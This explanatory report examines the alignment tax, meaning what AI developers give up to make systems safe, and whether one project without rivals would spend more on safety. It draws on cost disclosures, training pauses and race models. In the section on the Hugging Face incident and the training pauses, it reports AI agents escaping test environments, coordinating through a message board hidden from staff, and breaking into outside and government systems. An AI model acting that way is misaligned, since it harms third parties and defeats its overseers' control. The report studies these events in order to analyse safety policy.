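# Would a single AI project with no rivals spend more on safety?

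## The alignment tax and the argument that competition makes it unaffordable

The alignment tax, which some writers call the safety tax, is what a developer gives up to align an AI system, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, instead of building an equally powerful system without that assurance. Alignment may take more money, more researchers, more months of testing, or more compute (the chips and running time used to train and run a model), or it may result in a product that does less. Developers can choose not to accept these losses, and one that does accept them may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

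The people who face this choice run frontier developers, the companies or projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. Competition among these developers is intense. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese companies in September 2026. It also reports that the big American companies released ten to twelve or more new or updated models that month. Industry insiders told Mills (2026) the same month, in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

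Some people draw the radical conclusion that all frontier work should go into a single project, national or international, with no rival that could overtake it. They argue that this project would be able to take the care that competing developers could not. The argument depends on several separate claims, the last of which is the weakest, although the reasoning can sound almost self-evident.

### The forms the tax takes

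In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment as an AI system trying to do what you want it to do. By that definition, a system that fails through lack of skill is not misaligned, so the alignment tax includes the cost of giving a system the right aim but not the cost of making it generally competent. Most writers use "alignment tax" and "safety tax" interchangeably and also count the cost of monitoring a system or restricting its use.

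Around the turn of 2023, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model does on some task than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

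Leike also proposed expressing lost performance in units of compute. If an aligned model needs T percent more compute per answer to recover the performance it lost on a task, the tax is T percent. For example, a model that has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100 percent. The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores on standard tests.

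A developer can also bear the alignment tax by not selling a product. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the harm a misaligned system could do, places safety measures on a scale from those that burden the developer little to refusing to train or deploy a model with unmanageable risks. Redwood suggests measuring each one by how much it slows the developer's whole operation. A given measure might slow it as much as running all the company's compute and staff 20 percent slower.

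No single percentage describes the tax, because the amount of safety work a technology needs changes as it grows more powerful. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) contrasts problems that have a lasting solution, such as preventing building fires by using materials that do not burn, with problems like computer security, where each advance opens new ways to attack and the defenders never finish. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to mix the two. Weak systems need little safety work and mature ones need only routine upkeep, so the need peaks in between, when the research has to be done. The height of that peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay. If safety never needs more than 0.1 percent of what is spent on capability research (the work meant to make models more powerful), paying should be relatively easy. If it needs a thousand times as much, Cotton-Barratt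 thinks only very serious coordination would be enough.

*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the truth probably lies in between, and the case for a single project depends on that being right. With no tax, competing developers would align their systems anyway. With the maximum tax, even a project without rivals could not build a system that was both aligned and useful, though it would find it easier to refuse to build an unaligned one.

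### Yudkowsky's claim and Christiano's two responses

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, argued that an aligned advanced AI takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders cannot always use the fastest methods. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25 percent chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. He proposed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supported this mostly by analogy with other engineering, such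 as space probes that nobody can repair after launch, and with a list of likely delays, including human review of the system's major actions. He had no measurements, so the 50 percent is an experienced guess.

Much of the idea's present use comes from Christiano's talk "Current work in AI alignment", which the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, lists under 3 April 2020. He distinguished two responses to the tax. The first is to get developers and governments to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate to accept it together. The second is for researchers to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align ahead of other kinds, or by finding an aligned version of an existing algorithm that adds little tax.

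*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce the alignment tax. It improved a model's alignment by adding synthetic text to its training data. The method needs no new algorithm and, according to the paper, had a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper gives both as reasons to expect adoption, arguing that developers are more likely to use a safety technique that is simple to implement and reduces capabilities only a little.

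A single project is one way to get developers to accept the alignment tax, as are laws that bind every developer and agreements among companies. Work that reduces the tax weakens the case for all three, because competing developers will adopt a safety measure that adds little expense or delay even if the industry's structure stays the same.

### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the argument for a single project runs as follows.

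1. Some measures that make AI systems safer are costly.
2. A rival that skips those measures gains on a developer that takes them.
3. The gain is large enough to deter developers from caution.
4. A single project has no rivals, so the deterrent is gone.
5. The resources that the race used to absorb go to safety work, and that work makes the systems safer.

Few people dispute that some safety measures use resources, slow development or lower performance, but people disagree about how much. The evidence comes from developers' records of the compute, staff time, delay and lost test scores associated with particular measures.

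A rival could plausibly gain by skipping burdensome safety measures, though there are exceptions. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He added that the products differed in other ways, so the comparison proves little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, says only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" face a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. However, some alignment work is what customers pay for. Leike reported that people on average clearly preferred a small version of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to an unaligned model more than a hundred times its size. That comparison did not count content restrictions, the measures most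 likely to drive customers away. Better evidence would come from how customers, investors and staff respond when one developer adopts a burdensome safety measure and another does not.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the gain is large enough to deter caution. Rodriguez (2026) gives the current version of this claim in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, arguing that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. No company therefore wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that slowing down would be safer. Developers have worried about this for years. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI says it is concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".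 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on a race to AGI, adds that many people treat safety and capability as substitutes, so that spending on one slows the other.

Leike guessed that even a 10 percent tax on everything a model does might be prohibitive in a market where business customers can switch models cheaply. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a June 2026 forum post, points out that a developer could reserve the expensive treatment for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. If those are 0.1 percent of all actions and each costs 100 times as much as usual, the total bill rises by about 10 percent. This works only if developers can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, and the post only sketches ways to do so. Leike similarly argued that a heavy tax may be tolerable on AI systems that do alignment research inside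 a company, because they do not compete for customers. If the alignment work for a new model would cost 1 percent of the model's development budget before tax, a 1,000 percent tax raises that to 11 percent, provided the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next.

Race models are mathematical games in which developers trade safety against the chance of finishing first. They show under which assumptions a rival's gain discourages caution. Evidence on whether those assumptions are realistic comes from experiments in which people or language models play such games, and from what real developers do and say under pressure.

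A single project would be completely free of competitive pressure to spend less on safety only if it had no rivals anywhere. A merger of the Western companies would leave the Chinese ones as rivals, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that teams inside one project may keep racing each other. The closest available evidence is how developers behave when they are far ahead compared with when a competitor is close.

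### Why the absence of rivals does not guarantee more safety

A project with no rivals might not spend more on safety. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $50 million directly and would lose it another $80 million of business to a less careful rival. If the developer values the reduction in risk at $100 million, it skips the measure when it has a rival, because the total cost is $130 million, but buys it when it has none, because the cost falls to $50 million. If it values the reduction at only $40 million, it skips the measure with or without a rival.

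Suppose a safety measure is worth V to a developer, costs C directly, and would cause a loss of R to rivals. A developer in a race adopts the measure when V > C + R, while a developer without rivals adopts it when V > C. Removing rivals therefore changes the decision only for measures whose value to the developer lies between C and C + R. People who argue for a single project usually take for granted that most neglected safety measures fall in that range.

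Leike accepted that competitive markets make large alignment taxes unaffordable, but he did not think competition was the only reason developers resist them. Even for a monopolist, a less capable model is worth less to customers, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid to use the unaligned model.

Redwood's post distinguishes developers by their motives. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values and cuts corners only because of an outside constraint, such as a competitor a year behind. Removing the competitor should free this developer to spend more on safety. In the post's other case, limited political will, the developer puts much less weight on the risks and acts only when employees or other stakeholders push. Removing the competitor would not change that developer's priorities.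 The two would look much alike from outside during the race, since both spend little on safety and can blame their rivals.

Even a sensible developer would also value safety too little. The International AI Safety Report notes that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms fall on third parties. Economists call these harms externalities. In the example above, the measure might be worth billions to everyone else but only $40 million to the developer, and a single project would not close that gap unless it answered to the people at risk. Race models can separate this cause from competition. In the three-lab model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the contest for first place explains only part of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing labs and labs under a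 common rule.

Removing rivals can also weaken a project's incentive to spend on safety. Forethought notes that competing developers may scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. People call this a race to the top. A single project would lose these incentives along with the harmful ones, and Forethought says it does not know which set is stronger.

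Redwood gives a reason to expect a richer developer to be more careful. If each increase in a developer's power to make progress is worth less to it than the last, it will give up more progress for safety as it grows, and a merged project would be larger than any of its parts. But this argument assumes a reasonable developer, and Redwood warns that the effect is weaker than it looks because advances leak between companies.

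A single project would still have to take any extra compute for safety from people who want it for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so more compute for safety means less for one of the other two. The direct evidence on this question is whether the safety share, the fraction of a developer's research compute or staff that goes to safety work, rises when competitive pressure eases.

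Even if more money does go to safety, its effect depends on whether researchers know what to do with it. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, considered a plan in which the leading companies pause when they are close to superintelligence and use their lead over the next competitor to work on alignment. He wrote that its success would depend on whether the companies care about alignment, whether they actually use up the lead when the time comes, and how good their alignment teams are. Cotton-Barratt raised the further possibility that some safety work cannot usefully begin until systems reach a certain capability, and that some takes time to think through however many people work on it. The relevant evidence is what past increases in safety staff and compute have produced, and what alignment researchers say is holding them back.

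## What safety measures have cost AI developers

The estimates of the alignment tax described so far, such as Yudkowsky's 50 percent more time and Leike's 10 percent, were guesses. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave figures for safety measures they had taken. Most of the figures come from the companies, which benefit from appearing careful, and outsiders can check few of the figures.

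Some of these costs, such as the compute used to monitor a model, would remain in a project without rivals. A pause in training would hurt such a project less, because no competitor would be training in the meantime.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that they also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff later explained that the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board the company did not know about.

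Experts told *Fortune* that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. It also isolated risky work more strictly, which it said took substantial engineering and delayed frontier research.

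OpenAI could probably have prevented the incident with protections it already had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company later tested its safeguards and concluded that the ones on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack. It did not explain why the July tests ran without them. Competitive pressure is one possible reason. Another is that staff failed to foresee the danger, which could also happen in a single project with no rivals.

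### Monitoring what models do

Automated monitoring systems check a model's behaviour while it trains or works, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks and then to staff, who can stop the activity. Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, including internal use of frontier models and the largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

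Afterwards OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of tools by Astra, a more powerful model it had not yet released. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but listed it as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

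OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, with large differences between types of work. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning needs a great deal of it because the model has to attempt each task many times. If the monitored work took up a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would use 5 percent of the total. OpenAI did not give the real fraction, so its estimate cannot be used to calculate how much monitoring slows the company's whole operation, which is the measure Redwood recommends.

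This cost recurs for as long as OpenAI trains models, and most of it falls on research. OpenAI will not pass it on to customers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Leike expected developers to tolerate a heavier tax on internal systems than on products, and OpenAI's decision is consistent with this. The company also limits the expense by running its most demanding checks only on behaviour that the cheaper ones flag.

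Customers do bear part of the burden, through disruptions to their work. OpenAI uses similar monitoring on the public version of Astra, and warned that it may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for businesses using OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI did not estimate how often legitimate work would be disrupted.

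### Pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. Other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so most of the delay presumably fell on capability research.

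Forlini described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. The Hugging Face incident was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had also found that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. OpenAI therefore kept its commitment at some expense, having made it before knowing how large that expense would be.

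Constantin reported that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. By 2 September, it had disclosed a temporary pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal one.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news article, links this pause to a series of security breaches. In one, an agent on a training task got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. In another, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. The article says it was unclear whether the pause had ended.

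Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, discussed the September pause in an essay on 30 November. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that it had come at a real competitive cost, and that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They gave no figure for that cost. Any estimate would have to allow for the staff and chips that OpenAI could use for other work during the pause, and for whether its rivals gained anything.

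Each pause is a one-off cost, but a developer that has to pause after every serious incident will incur it repeatedly. All three of these pauses came after agents had broken out of their restrictions somewhere, so they are weak evidence of how much caution developers would choose in advance. By then, the alternative to pausing was to continue with safeguards that had visibly failed.

### Withheld and restricted releases

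A developer can also finish a model and keep some or all of it from customers. The longest such delay in this report is Anthropic's, with Claude Mythos Preview. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article critical of the company in the newsletter techtrenches.dev, quotes an October post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June 2026 and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April the company had described the model as too dangerous for the public, so it accepted the delay because of what the model could do, before any accident required it. The article also says that Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve.

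OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections. It released Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the warning about the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI did not say when it would otherwise have launched, so safety work may have delayed the release by more or less than 27 days.

The restrictions on the released model last longer than the delay did. OpenAI first gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later to people doing defensive work. In its tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Legitimate security researchers lose most from this, because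 their requests can look much like an attacker's.

A company without rivals would also lose sales by withholding a product, as Leike pointed out about monopolists. But it would not lose its lead, which is the loss Amodei stressed in the case of Mythos.

Amodei claims more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead many times for the sake of its mission. The newsletter writer thezvi only partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term losses, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

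### Delay before training

Amodei also announced in that essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data, and it usually uses the most computing power. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

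Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. If so, it is the clearest example of a developer slowing its research when it was not responding to a failure of its own, although it followed months of incidents across the industry.

The delay was only part of the expense. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing the backlog is mostly a one-time expense, but the clusters will need upkeep, and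 the staff will be a continuing cost for as long as they stay in their new roles. Some of their work also protects Anthropic's trade secrets and would be worth paying for on commercial grounds alone.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half the lead one US developer might have over another, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other delays, assuming that rivals continue at full speed and that each week of delay shortens the lead by a week.

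| Delay | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 months | 133% | 67% | 33% |

Since Amodei's figures describe leads that developers rarely exceed, a delay will often use up a larger share of the real lead. A company that is one month ahead and waits six weeks ends up behind. The table also suggests that most of the competitive disadvantage of caution comes from other US companies. Merging them would remove that part, and if Amodei's estimate of the gap is right, the merged company could wait six weeks and still be ahead of a Chinese competitor.

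A delay loses more progress when a developer's models are improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much improvement as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so the equivalent delay could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 weeks.

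However, delaying the start of pretraining may not delay the finished model by the same amount. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using the time and compute for later stages of their training. Techtrenches.dev raises a similar doubt, since only Anthropic knows the original start date and decides when the work is good enough.

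There is some evidence that the delay was real. According to the techtrenches.dev article, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

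Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this does not mean investors welcomed the delay, because a major stock index was adding the company that day, which obliged some funds to buy.

### A 14-day wait before new models help with research

Developers increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. Anthropic said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. During the wait, staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and he wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer.

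Research continues during those 14 days because staff still have the previous model, so Anthropic loses the extra help that the new one would have given. If the new model made capability research 10 percent faster than its predecessor did, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of about a day and a half of work. If it doubled the speed, the loss would be a full 14 days. The loss recurs with every new frontier model, so the total also depends on how often Anthropic trains one.

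A 14-day wait will slow developers more as models do more of the research. METR attributed around 80 percent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. This trend is also the reason for the wait, which gives staff time to assess a model before it helps develop its successor. The rule is therefore easiest to adopt now, and a developer that finds 14 days easy today has not shown that it would accept the same wait when a new model doubles its speed.

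Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic follows the rule. Techtrenches.dev points out that the company itself decides which work counts as capability and which as safety, and that Amodei did not promise to publish a record of which projects used the new model.

### Testing before release

Testing takes staff and compute, but its main drawback is delay, because a finished model earns nothing while people are still testing it. The most direct report of a developer cutting back on a safety measure under pressure also concerns testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess the risks of new models, down from several months. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

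Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks, and where they do, a shorter schedule loses nothing. But other dangers may appear only after people have spent a long time with a model, and faster tests don't help with those. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how good the tests were. Still, it is closer to the situation that supporters of a single project describe than anything OpenAI or Anthropic reported about 2026, because the people involved said that rivals were the reason for spending less time on safety.

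Outside testing also burdens developers in ways other than delay. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the evaluators are getting useful access but less than the promise implied, because full access is expensive and inconvenient and would expose the companies' intellectual property. METR's study of Anthropic was similarly limited because the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A developer with no competitors would have less reason to guard its methods from evaluators, although it would still have to protect them from thieves and foreign governments.

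## Formal models of developers racing each other

Anthropic's six-week delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Whether a loss of that size deters a developer from caution depends on how badly it wants to win, how close its rivals are and how they would respond. Race models express these factors mathematically. The modeller sets rules for who wins and what causes a disaster, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. The conclusions apply to real developers only as far as the rules resemble real competition.

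### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

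Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety s. The trailing team can still win by setting its own safety just below s − D, because it then has the higher score. Its AI would work with a probability of about s − D, so undercutting the leader is worth s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it receives 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s. The trailing team therefore undercuts only when

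s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it sets s = D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. The trailing team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the trailing team gains nothing by cutting safety. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe. If enmity then rises to 1, the same lead supports a safety level of only 0.5.

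The formula gives the most safety that the leader can keep, but a less safe outcome is possible. If the leader in the first example expects its rival to drop all precautions, it has to cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to stay ahead. The rival loses whatever it does, so it has no reason to change its choice, and this outcome is also an equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues report only the safer equilibrium.

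In this model, the only drawback of safety is that it sets a team back in the race. A team without rivals would therefore choose total safety, so the model can show how rivalry reduces safety but not how careful a lone project would really be. Teams also cannot buy more capability or wait until they understand the technology better. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of the conclusions change.

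### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the less a team can compensate for lower capability by cutting corners. A team that abandons all precautions can make up for any difference in capability when μ is 1, but only a fifth of the largest possible difference when μ is 5.

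The average gap between the best team and the second best is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. With two teams it is a third of μ, and with five it is a sixth. Adding teams therefore makes it more likely that the leader has a close rival, and a leader with a close rival takes few safety precautions.

The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know no one's capabilities (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster in three examples, calculated with their formulas.

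| μ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every example, safety is highest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team without this information has to choose one level of safety for all circumstances. Cutting it slightly would raise the team's chance of winning a little, but would also add danger in all the cases where it was going to win anyway. In several of the examples, the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning by so much that the team chooses total safety. Once teams know where everyone stands, some of them discover that the race is close, and the leader in a close race cuts its precautions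 sharply. Teams that discover a wide gap are under less pressure to cut precautions, but those that were already completely safe cannot become safer.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. A weak team rarely beats several others, so at high μ adding teams can reduce the danger, from 3 percent to 1 percent in the last example. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader will also take risks if the second team is strong, and adding teams makes a strong second team more likely.

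The model makes close races especially dangerous because the smallest advantage in score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) varies how decisive a small advantage is. It finds that public information is less dangerous than private information unless small advantages are very likely to bring victory, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. AI developers publish test results for the models they release but keep quiet about many unreleased ones, so their situation lies between the last two columns of the table. Companies that finish second can also usually stay in the market, so the warning about information applies less strongly to them than to states fighting over a decisive weapon.

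Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which they consider the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Their formula implies that the effect on safety depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, all of them know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.4. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 1.0, their lead over the remaining team is 0.5, and they can be completely safe. If the bottom two merge instead, with a combined capability of 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

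The paper gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but enmity between American companies is unlikely to equal enmity between the United States and China. If enmities differ, the leader's safety depends on whichever rival has the lowest ratio of D to e. Suppose the second team is a domestic competitor with a D of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, and the third is a foreign one with a D of 0.5 and an enmity of 1. Each limits the leader's safety to 0.5, so merging the two domestic teams would make no difference. A merger of American companies could similarly do little for safety if their leaders fear a Chinese victory much more than they fear each other's.

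### Companies that race at a loss

In Armstrong's model, each team's capability is fixed from the start. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets companies choose how fast to go. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

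In one formal model, when more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. The industry moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. This result is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that competition diverts resources from safety, and real developers also have to divide compute and staff between speed and safety.

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to benefit on balance from achieving AGI. Above that number, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the companies race anyway. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe harms a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete for the prize.

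Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 10 to a company, a catastrophe is a loss of 30 for every company, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. The expected value of winning is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. If a rival wins, the company gains nothing and its expected value is −0.4 × 30 = −12. Every company would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather do it itself. This could explain why some executives warn publicly about the technology while spending billions to develop it.

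The result depends on each company believing that its rivals will continue without it. A company that thought its withdrawal would stop the race would withdraw, because zero is better than −6. Expecting withdrawal to stop the race might be realistic with one rival, but probably not with a dozen.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of companies is below a critical number, because companies then increase their safety work along with their speed. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

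This partly supports the last step in the argument for a single project, in which resources once spent on racing go to safety. The finding about fragmentation assumes that total resources stay the same as the number of companies changes, so merging companies slows the industry. But a real merger might also bring in government money, which, according to the paper's result on resources, would make AGI arrive earlier, even if it also made AGI safer.

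In the same model, adding a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. A private company that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach can have a similar effect, because competitors respond by slowing down too. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capability research would be a weak commitment of this kind, since outsiders cannot confirm that the company follows it.

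### One developer with a large advantage

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined what happens when compute becomes cheaper for all developers or for only one of them. A developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, with these results:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

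A and B represent how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β represent how quickly results grow with compute. The important quantity is θ, which represents how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. A large θ means a heavy alignment tax, while a negative θ would mean that more powerful systems were easier to make safe.

The safety figure is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 percent chance that it doesn't cause one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' performance, so a small advantage helps but does not guarantee a win. The winner receives 1 if no disaster happens, and every developer takes a loss if one does. Each developer also pays for the compute it uses.

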